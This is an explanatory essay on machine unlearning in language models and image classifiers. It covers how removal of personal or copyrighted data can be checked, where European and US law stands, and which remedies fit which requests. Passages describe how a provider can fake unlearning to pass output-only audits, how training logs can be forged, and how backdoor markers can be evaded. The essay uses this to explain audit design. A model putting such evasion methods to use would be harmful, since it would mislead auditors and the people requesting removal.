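In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two such fakes for image classifiers, models that assign each picture to a category. The first is for requests to remove a whole category, such as every photograph of one person. It retrains only the network's final layer, so that the model gives confused answers about that category.

The second fake is for requests to remove particular pictures, and it doesn't change the model. It keeps a list of the removed pictures. When someone submits one of them, it returns the model's answer to a different picture of the same category, one the model never trained on. The removed picture then looks like any other unseen picture.

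They ran three tests on both fakes, including LiRA, that use only the model's outputs. The first fake passed as genuine unlearning in 97.0% of trials and the second in 97.7%. The lowest rate for any combination of test and dataset was 94.2%.

A cleverer test of the same outputs would not help much. Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such test can tell an honest service from a fake one. If the probabilities of the fake's answers to question $t$ differ from the honest ones by at most $\varepsilon_t$ (in total variation, a standard measure of distance), the difference between the test's acceptance rates for the two services after $T$ questions is at most

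$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

If every $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.0001, that is less than 10 percentage points after 1,000 questions.

A chatbot company could fake a removal even more easily, because a question about Anna's address has to name or describe her, and a filter can look for that. If the filter always works, strangers still can't get her address unless the weights leak.

### Looking inside the model

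Zhou and colleagues' own test compares the internal representations of the removed pictures before and after the claimed unlearning. It measures four things:

- whether different units in the network become active
- how far the representation moves
- whether its nearest neighbours change
- whether it still sits close to other pictures of its category

The auditor makes the same measurements on pictures the model was meant to keep, because ordinary updates also change representations. The auditor then shuffles the labels "removed" and "kept" many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, and accepts the claim only if at least two of the four measures exceed a limit set from these shuffles.

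This test rejected 99.5% of the first kind of fake and 99.8% of the second. It accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of categories, across six unlearning methods including full retraining. When the request was to remove 10% of the pictures, sampled across the categories, it accepted 94.9% of genuine removals. The test took 4.4 seconds on the smallest setup.

The test was worse at catching a provider that removed just part of what was requested. When retraining left out only three quarters of that data, 84% of the category removals and 65% of the picture removals still passed. In Anna's case, the quarter that remained could include the page with her address.

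The rejection rates also depend on how the fakes work. Both fakes leave the internal representations unchanged, which is what the test detects, so the rates don't apply to a provider that designs a fake to pass the test. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a fake would take a lot of computation, because the most direct way to learn what the representations should look like is to carry out the unlearning first.

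The test also requires the auditor to have access to the removed data, matching retained data, and the internal activity of both the original and the unlearned model. Zhou and colleagues assume that the system reports this activity accurately and leave open how to check that the public is using the model the auditor tested.

They suggest extending the method to models that generate text. But there it would also face the problem that a language model treated with RMU, which scrambles internal representations, might pass a test for internal change while still holding the fact.

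### Markers planted before training

A requester can prepare for an audit by planting a marker in the data. Anna might add an invented detail to her own web page, such as a pet's unusual name, and ask the chatbot about it before and after the removal. If the chatbot gives the name before but not after, that is some evidence that the company removed the page.

The usual marker for image models is a backdoor, a set of altered examples that teach the model an odd response to a hidden pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SMS* why its disappearance proves little about the genuine examples. Under exact unlearning, the provider deletes the marked and genuine examples together and retrains the model, so the loss of the marker is fair evidence that both are gone. Approximate methods make the model lose the marked examples much faster than the genuine ones, so the marker can vanish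 while the genuine examples still affect the model.

Their alternative embeds a secret seed in each genuine example and trains the model to represent the whole example, including the seed. The user then trains a small checker that looks for the seed in the model's outputs. This method ties the seed to the real data and works with approximate unlearning. However, the provider has to add the representation task to its training. The design assumes that the provider is honest during training and might cheat only when asked to remove something.

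Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that other researchers have shown that a dishonest provider can get around backdoor checks. A more basic problem for Anna is that a marker has to be in the data before training, so she can't mark a page that somebody else wrote years ago.

### Training logs

A training log records the batch used at each step and the weights before and after it. An auditor can pick some steps, repeat them, and compare the results with the log. The results won't match exactly on different hardware, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the last digits. The auditor therefore has to allow a small error.

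Thudi and colleagues meant their forged steps to fit within that allowance. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the normal error for several types of network and found that existing forgeries often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who measures the normal error and sets the limit accordingly would catch these forgeries.

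A better forgery might still succeed. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a batch of valid examples that produces exactly the same update is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery. This is only partly reassuring, because a dishonest provider would engineer the data, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

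Logs also take up a lot of space. A thousand checkpoints of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need 5.6 petabytes. The auditor would also have to see the training data, which contains other people's personal information.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *zkUnlearner*, the provider first publishes a commitment to its training data and model, which hides them but prevents the provider from changing them later. When someone asks for removal, the provider retrains without the items they named, commits to the new model, and proves that it was trained only on the remaining committed data.

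The proof uses a hidden table of bits, each of which switches one piece of data on or off during training. A bit can control a whole example or part of one, such as a face in a photograph. Because the table is hidden, outsiders can't see which items the provider removed or how many.

Proving that the calculations were correct isn't enough to prevent forging, because the provider might choose batches that imitate the effect of Anna's page. The system therefore makes the provider pick batches with a verifiable random function, which produces random choices that the provider can't control and anyone can check. Near-duplicates remain a problem, since a copy of her page would have the same effect in any batch. The provider therefore also has to prove how similar each example's update is to the removed example's update, and the system flags those that are suspiciously close.

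Such a proof is the strongest evidence available about what a provider did, but the provider must fully retrain the model for each round of requests and then produce the proof. Few providers of large language models would retrain from scratch in response to a single request. The method is also designed for supervised learning, in which every example has a label. Even a perfect proof would cover only the items Anna named, not other pages with her address.

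### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning comes with a mathematical bound on how far the result can be from a model that never had the data. Let $M_u$ be the unlearned model and $M_r$ the result of a reference procedure that uses only the retain set. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_r \in S] + \delta,$$

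and the same holds with $M_u$ and $M_r$ swapped. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the probabilities can differ as a ratio, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance.

For example, $S$ could be all the models that answer a question about Anna with "14 Linden Street". If the reference procedure produces such a model with probability one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, unlearning produces one with probability at most about 1.1 in a million plus $\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is 50, the multiplier is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ and the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

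The guarantee of a certified method covers every possible test of the model, including tests nobody has invented yet, which no set of prompts can do. But most certified methods work only when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and a language model's loss isn't. Sarmasarkar and colleagues list only a handful of methods without this restriction. One of them, rewind-to-delete, goes back to an earlier checkpoint and continues training without the removed data. Its proof applies only when every training step uses the whole dataset, and nobody trains large language models that way.

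A certificate also depends on the provider having followed the method. Thudi and colleagues therefore say it must come with a check of the procedure.

### Auditing the guarantees

Sarmasarkar and colleagues test whether a method meets its stated $\varepsilon$. The auditor sets aside candidate batches, picks half of them at random, trains a model on that half and the retained data, and then unlearns that half. The auditor then uses the resulting model to guess which candidate batches were in the training data, and may skip the uncertain ones. The auditor repeats this many times.

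If the method works, every run should end close to the same reference model, which was trained on none of the candidate batches. When $\delta$ is zero, any two results are then within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so the guesses can't be much better than chance. With two equally likely batches and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no test could be right more than 55% of the time. A higher success rate would show that $\varepsilon$ is larger than claimed.

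The experiments used small images from CIFAR-100 and text by Shakespeare. For two certified methods, including rewind-to-delete, the audit found only very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$, consistent with their guarantees. For methods without a guarantee, including gradient ascent on the forget set and fine-tuning on the retain set, the lower bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. Such high values are possible because the audit uses many batches at once. With 200 batches, there are about $10^{59}$ ways to choose half of them, so identifying most of the right ones is overwhelming evidence.

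A high lower bound clearly shows that the method failed. This can happen when the probability of the removed text is pushed too low as well as when it is left too high. A low bound is weaker evidence of success, because a better guesser might have produced a higher one. Auditors also have to train and unlearn many models, and they need to know the starting weights and the order of the data. The audit can therefore show whether a method works on a small scale, but not whether a particular company used it on a particular model.

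### Access, guarantee and cost

| Evidence | What the auditor needs | What a pass supports | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the chatbot | Public access | A low leak rate for the kinds of question asked | Thousands of answers per fact |
| Representation test | Internal activity of both models, and the removed data | The model changed in response to the request | Seconds for a small classifier |
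| Planted markers | Public access, and a marker in place before training | The marked data is gone, if the provider retrained | Preparation by the requester |
| Training log | Training data and checkpoints | The listed data could have produced the model | Storage and repeated training steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments to the data and the model | The provider retrained without the listed items | Full retraining, plus the proof |
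| Certified unlearning | Evidence that the provider followed the method | The model is close to one without the data | Special training, and many runs to audit the method |

Only the questions in the first row test for the fact itself. The other methods test what happened to particular data, and Anna's address may have reached the model through data that nobody listed. A good auditor would therefore ask many questions about the address and also examine what the company did. If the company allows only public access, the auditor can report what the chatbot reveals but not what the model holds.

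### What a checkable claim has to state

The claim "We have removed your address" is too vague to check. Xu and colleagues propose a rule for making such claims testable. The provider lists every path by which the fact could come out, every kind of access to test, and when to test them. Before seeing any results, it also sets limits on how much of the fact may remain, how low the model's utility may be, and how much unrelated information may change. The claim passes only if every combination of path, access and time meets all the limits.

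For Anna, a claim in this form might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | That Anna Keller lived at 14 Linden Street, in any wording, including a reply that gives only the street |
| Access | The public chatbot, version 4.1, with web search off; nobody tested the weights or the backups |
| Tests | 3,000 answers, each to a new wording that the auditor kept secret, put to both the old and the new version |
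| Thresholds | No leaks, which means a rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence; at least 98% of earlier correct answers about Linden Street and the Keller family's public business still correct |
| Period | From 1 March until the next change to the weights, with a new test after each change |

The auditor tests the old version too, because finding no leaks after the removal shows nothing if the chatbot never gave out the address. If the address appeared in 200 of 3,000 answers before the removal and in none afterwards, the questions were suitable for detecting the leak. The auditor keeps their wording secret so that the company can't prepare answers, and can ask some of them from ordinary accounts to check that the public gets the same model.

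The note about the weights and backups matters as much as the results, because it limits the claim to strangers who use the chatbot and excludes an employee who copies the weights. The claim also applies only until the company's next update.

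## What does the law ask for, and which methods could meet it?

Anna might accept a claim that covers only the public chatbot, and only until the next update. Such a claim might not be enough legally, because the rules on erasure assume that a company can find a piece of data and delete it. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) compared European privacy law with the available methods and concluded that companies can't yet meet many of the law's requirements.

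### Erasure and rectification

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, Anna can ask a company to erase her personal data. The company must act without undue delay. The usual deadline is one month, but the company can extend it by two months if her request is complex or it has many requests to handle.

Anna needs a legal ground for erasure, and the company can refuse if an exception applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, lists the grounds and exceptions in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), its report on how organisations handle erasure requests. Two of the six grounds could fit her case: the company used her data unlawfully, or she has successfully objected to its use. The others cover data the company no longer needs, withdrawn consent, a legal duty to erase, and data that an online service collected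 from a child. The five exceptions protect free expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archives and research, and legal claims. None of them obviously covers a private person's old address.

Article 16 gives her a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected. If the chatbot presents 14 Linden Street as her current home, that information has been wrong since 2019. But an accurate correction would say that she used to live there, which she also doesn't want strangers to know. This right is more useful to someone whom a chatbot wrongly describes as a criminal.

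Many organisations struggle to erase even ordinary records. In 2025, 32 authorities questioned 764 organisations, from small firms to public bodies, and rated their overall compliance as average. Some had no written procedure for requests, some misused the exceptions, and many found it hard to delete data from backups. Some tried to anonymise data instead of deleting it, but used techniques that didn't work. When it announced the results, the EDPB called erasure one of the rights that people use most often.

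### Do the weights contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain no personal data, Anna's right covers the stored training text and the chatbot's answers but not the model. Hamburg's privacy authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, and that storing one is therefore not processing under the GDPR. California's legislature took the opposite view that year, amending the state's privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

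The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects any general answer. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so an authority has to examine each model. To count as anonymous, a model has to pass two tests, taking into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant.
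- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant.

Both tests apply to every person in the training data, so a model fails if even one address in a million is easy to obtain. The first test also covers extraction by people with direct access to the weights, which an output filter can't prevent. The board accepts that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If the company can't show an authority that its measures work, the authority can treat that as a violation in itself.

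This is a high standard for approximate unlearning, given how often retraining restored removed facts. It is easier to meet if few people can reach the model. The board would allow different levels of testing for a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same information can likewise be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another that has the means to identify someone. An organisation that publishes information for anyone to use has to consider the most capable likely readers. The board's example is a press release, which investigative journalists will read. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes weights should expect people to retrain them.

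France's authority, the CNIL, takes a position between Hamburg's and the board's. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, it wants companies to examine the model itself rather than infer its contents from the training data. But it accepts that a company generally can't identify a particular person within a model, and can respond to a request by demonstrating this. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that this could become a loophole. Anna can make the loophole harder to use by sending the company the exact question that produced her address, because a company that has just reproduced the answer will struggle to argue that it can't find her. The board's opinion suggests letting people submit such reports so that the company can reproduce the problem and try unlearning methods on it.

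### Can Anna demand a retrained model?

Lawyers disagree about whether people can demand full retraining. Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argue in a 2023 article, quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, that Article 17 entitles people to it because no other method has a proven guarantee. The CNIL says a company may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much.

The CNIL's view seems stronger in Anna's case, and only partly because of cost. If the company misses a page that gives her address, it could spend a lot on retraining and the new model could still reveal the address. The argument for retraining is better when someone objects only to the use of particular documents.

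In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026), the EDPB acknowledges that companies can't easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology. For sensitive categories such as health, religion or sexual orientation, it says a company should filter out the data before and after collection, then test whether any can be extracted from the model, and monitor the model's outputs. If sensitive data still appears in an answer, the company should block it immediately, for instance with a stronger output filter, and consider unlearning in the longer term. The board adds that unlearning could replace filters or retraining if it can ever guarantee deletion.

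These stages apply only when the company collected the sensitive data incidentally and its work is like a search engine's in relevant ways. The board took the approach from a 2019 ruling on search engines by the EU's Court of Justice, which limited an operator's duties to its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A home address isn't in a sensitive category, so the stages don't directly apply to Anna's case, but it would be odd to demand more for an address than for a medical diagnosis.

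The draft is more directly useful to her on prevention. It lists leaving out online directories where anyone can look up a person's name and address as one safeguard that could help a company justify scraping. It also suggests an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts.

Authorities can go further if the company trained the model unlawfully. Under the board's 2024 opinion, they can impose a fine or temporarily limit processing, or they can order the company to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, and an authority may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible.

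Erasing the whole dataset while keeping the model could be the worst of these options for Anna. It leaves the weights unchanged and destroys the text that the company would need to retrain the model and an auditor would need to check it. Before ordering this, an authority should decide what will happen to the model.

Companies that trained a model unlawfully also have a reason to make it anonymous. The board considers that if a model is truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training doesn't affect its later use. Authorities can still punish the training itself. But a company has a lot to gain from a successful anonymity claim, so authorities should be sceptical of one that rests on the company's own tests.

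### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Authorities have little experience using these powers against language models. The best-known attempt was by the Garante, Italy's privacy authority, which acted after press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 (*provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). It temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy and lifted the ban in April. In November 2024 it fined the company 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign.

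The authority found that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training before it began using personal data, had told people too little about this use, had not checked users' ages, and had not reported the March incident as a data breach. It also found that OpenAI had failed to run an earlier information campaign. According to Chiara (2025), the authority also found that OpenAI had broken the duty to keep personal data accurate. Neither the fine nor the campaign required OpenAI to remove anything from a model.

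On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national authority could act. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, but on 15 February Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The court held that the Italian case should then have moved to Ireland.

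The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were already over. The court answered that judges would then have to decide whether a violation was over, which is part of the merits, before deciding who was competent to hear the case. It did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, and whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully remains undecided. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, describes it as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision, but the court's published reasons don't support that.

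*Establish, Then Escape?* argues that the ruling could leave some conduct beyond any authority's reach, because Ireland's power depends on the Irish establishment and so may not cover violations that ended before that establishment existed. The paper's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no EU establishment, which a dozen European authorities are investigating. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could halt all of those cases by opening an office in one country.

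This worry is serious for past violations but weaker for removal requests. If a chatbot still gives out Anna's address, the problem is ongoing, and the lead authority can act on it. The court also mentioned exceptions that let other authorities take urgent provisional measures or handle purely local cases.

### When several firms share one model

Suppose a developer trains a model, a second firm fine-tunes it for estate agents, and a third puts it in an app. Anna sees only the app. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that firms in such a chain usually know only the firms directly before and after them. The researchers call the models that others derive from an original "models in the dark", because nobody has a full list of them.

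She can send her request to any of the three, and doesn't first have to prove that its model contains her data. What the firm owes to others depends on how it distributes the model:

| How the firm provides the model | What it must do after a valid erasure request | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As a service on its own servers | Deal with its own copy | The removal may not work |
| As weights, to known customers | Tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Customers may have built new models from the old weights |
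| As weights, to the public | Take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data, given the technology and the cost | Nobody knows who has a copy |

In the second case, the CNIL would also expect the firm to send customers a corrected version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. In the third case, correcting every copy is close to hopeless. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models, for example, over a billion times. The GDPR's duty to tell others after publication has no equivalent for rectification, so a correction to a public model may not spread beyond the firm that made the model.

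The app firm has duties of its own. According to the EDPB, a firm that deploys someone else's model should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. How thorough the check has to be depends on the risk. Under the draft anonymisation guidelines, if information is personal data for a firm that instructs another to run the model, it is also personal data for the firm following those instructions, which can't avoid the rules by saying that it couldn't identify Anna itself.

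The app firm can add a filter the same day. Only the developer is likely to have the training text, so it is better placed to change the weights. Under a sensible rule, whichever firm receives the request would block the answer at once and pass the request up the supply chain to the developer, which would send any correction back down. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest standard procedures for deciding who should act, and an update mechanism like those for ordinary software. Both would need firms to record who supplied their model and whom they supplied it to.

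### Is memorised text in a model a copy?

Copyright law raises a similar question about whether the weights of a model that can recite a song are a copy of the song or only make it possible to produce one.

In November 2025 two European courts ruled within a week of each other, and differently, on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it trained on. The High Court in London heard Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, whose image generator had trained on photographs from Getty's collection. It held that the generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs. A regional court in Munich then ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, a society that manages songwriters' rights, had brought over nine German songs. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that the memorised lyrics were copies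 inside the model, even though they existed there only as numerical values.

The rulings concern different laws and different evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word, while the London decision did not rest on evidence that a photograph could be recovered from the weights. Both are first-instance decisions. But if the Munich view prevails, an output filter won't be enough for a novelist whose book a model has memorised, because the unlawful copy would be in the weights.

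American courts have mostly asked whether training counts as fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to authors whose books were in the library and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to destroy any models, so any passages the models had memorised remained in them.

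Authors can try to settle the matter by contract instead, but the wording matters. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) quotes Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy, who warns musicians that a company's promise to remove songs from future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them.

### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used a harsher remedy. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition models it developed with its customers' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it collected from children without their parents' permission. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it gained from the data.

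These orders avoid the technical problem of unlearning, because a company that deletes all the weights doesn't have to work out which ones hold which customer's face. They also discourage unlawful collection, which a fine may not do, since a company can treat a fine as the price of a useful model.

They suited these cases because the models were small, had a narrow purpose, and depended heavily on the unlawful data. A general language model depends far less on any one person's data. A 1,000-token page about Anna would make up a billionth of a trillion-token training set, and deleting the model would take it away from everyone who uses it. The case for destruction is stronger if a developer knowingly built a large part of its training data from stolen records. In its US lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times has asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles.

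### Does unlearning serve these legal aims?

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that unlearning often doesn't meet legal requirements, because removing training data changes what a model learned from, while most legal claims concern what the model produces or how people use its output. They describe four gaps between unlearning and the law.

The model may still give the answer after Anna's page is deleted from the training data. Suppressing the answer doesn't remove the information from the weights. Users can also supply the missing information in a prompt. A harmless answer can still help with a harmful plan, and no change to the training data will prevent that. If a judge orders "unlearning" without saying which of these problems it should solve, the result may comply with the order without helping anyone.

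The evidence in the earlier sections supports all four points. But they are mainly reasons not to treat unlearning as a complete answer, and the law seldom demands one. The 2019 search engine ruling required operators to remove certain links on request, within their powers, but not to make the information vanish from the internet. The EDPB proposes a similar standard for generative AI, with filters now and better methods as they appear. A filter that cuts the number of strangers who find Anna's address from a thousand to ten is worth having, even if the address is still in the weights.

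This reply also has limits, because companies have little reason to develop better measures if an imperfect one is always good enough. A measure that is proportionate today may no longer be proportionate once somebody shows that a better one works at a reasonable price, and the board wants companies to keep up with such progress. The reply also depends on companies describing their measures honestly. If a company filters an answer and tells Anna it has erased her data, it has misled her, even if the filter was reasonable.

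### Which remedy suits which request?

A developer, a court or an authority can choose among five main remedies. This is roughly what each delivers for the four reasons people ask for removal:

| Remedy | Private address | Copyrighted text | Dangerous knowledge | Outdated fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Stops most strangers while the weights stay private | Stops long matching passages, but a copy may remain in the weights | Slows misuse, but determined users look for ways round it | Blocks the old answer without supplying the new one |
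| Editing | Can replace the address with "unknown", but the old one may be recoverable | Poor fit, because a book isn't a single fact | Poor fit, because an ability isn't a single fact | Supplies the new answer, though related facts may not change |
| Approximate unlearning | Makes the address less likely to appear, but retraining may restore it | Can stop word-for-word continuation, often with some loss of utility | Lowers test scores, but retraining usually restores the knowledge | Removes more than the user needs |
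| Retraining | Removes the influence of the listed pages, but others may still give the address | Works if near-copies go too | Best protection for public weights, if the filter is thorough | Works, but far too expensive for one fact |
| Destroying the model | Ends that model, but not copies elsewhere | The same | The same | Out of all proportion |

The evidence a company gives should match what it has promised. For a filter, it needs tests with many newly worded questions, a count of the harmless answers the filter wrongly blocks, and proof that the weights stay private. Editing requires questions about the edited fact, related facts and neighbouring subjects. Approximate unlearning requires all of this, plus relearning tests if anyone outside the company will get the weights. After retraining, an auditor should see what the company left out of the training data and still test for the fact.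 An order to destroy a model requires a list of every copy, including backups and models derived from it.

No remedy is perfect, so it matters who suffers when one fails:

| Reason for removal | Who is harmed if too little goes | Who is harmed if too much goes |
|---|---|---|
| Private address | Anna | Other people called Anna Keller, and users with ordinary questions about Linden Street |
| Copyrighted text | The author | Readers who want a summary, a criticism or a lawful quotation |
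| Dangerous knowledge | The public, including people who have never used the model | Students, doctors and security researchers |
| Outdated fact | Users who rely on the old answer | Users who ask about the past |

The company chooses the remedy but isn't listed in either column. It may lose customers or pay a fine, but most of the harm falls on people who had no part in its decision. That is a good reason to make the company prove that its remedy works, as the GDPR does, instead of making Anna prove that it failed.

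For Anna, the best available combination is an immediate filter and a search of the next model's training data for her address. Approximate unlearning could add some protection until the next model is ready, but it shouldn't delay the filter. If the developer has published the weights, the law can at most require it to warn others and publish a corrected version.

A novelist should ask for a filter that stops the model from outputting long passages of the book and, if courts come to treat model weights as copies, for unlearning that targets the exact wording. Prompting the model with sentences from the book is a good test, because the author knows exactly which text it must not produce. A better result on that test may be enough, even if the model can still discuss the plot.

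Dangerous knowledge calls for the opposite order. If the weights will be public, the developer should filter the data before training, because a failure can't be reversed after release and may hurt thousands of people. A developer that keeps the weights private can rely more on output filters and monitoring for misuse. For an outdated fact, editing the model or putting an up-to-date document in the prompt is usually enough, and if that fails, the user can often check the answer elsewhere.

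Removing data too aggressively can also create a new legal problem. Grasshoff and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, so a hospital can't accept an update that removes one patient's details but makes the model worse at diagnosis. They consider it unclear how much damage to a model would justify refusing a removal request.

### When removal hides what the public should know

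Suppose Karl Brandt, the former mayor of Eastford, took bribes and was convicted, and now asks the company to remove the conviction from its model. The exception for free expression and information exists for such cases, but the company decides first whether it applies. It has an incentive to agree to the removal, because Brandt may complain to an authority or sue if it refuses, whereas hardly anyone will notice if it agrees, since a voter who asks about him won't know that an answer is missing.

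Search engines have used a milder remedy for this problem for years. When one removes a link from the results for Brandt's name, the newspaper article stays online, and people can still find it by searching for "Eastford bribery trial". A filter that blocks only questions about Brandt by name would work in much the same way. Thorough unlearning would also remove the supporting facts about the trial, the payments and the builder who made them, so people could no longer get the story from the model by asking about the trial instead.

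Blunt filters can cause the same harm by accident. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal, when he had helped to expose the crime. The filter stopped the false claim, but it also prevented ChatGPT from telling anyone what Hood had really done. Another was David Mayer, a name shared by many people, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

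Governments can also ask for facts to be removed, and can threaten to ban models that don't comply. A state that wants people to forget a massacre could require every chatbot on sale to unlearn it. The weakness of approximate unlearning would help the public here, because anyone with the weights may be able to restore the facts with a little retraining. Filtering the training data and distilling the model into new weights resist this much better, so the methods that would best protect people from dangerous knowledge would also make censorship hardest to undo.

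Xu and colleagues distinguish the person who requests a removal from those who approve it and carry it out, and note that one party may hold several of these roles. The company can hold two of them with little harm when the request concerns a private person's address. When it concerns a public official, a crime or a historical event, someone independent should decide whether to approve it, after hearing an argument for keeping the information. The company could also publish how many requests it receives, what kinds of people or organizations make them, and how many it grants, without repeating the facts it removed. It should name any government that makes a request, since a state has no privacy of its own to protect.
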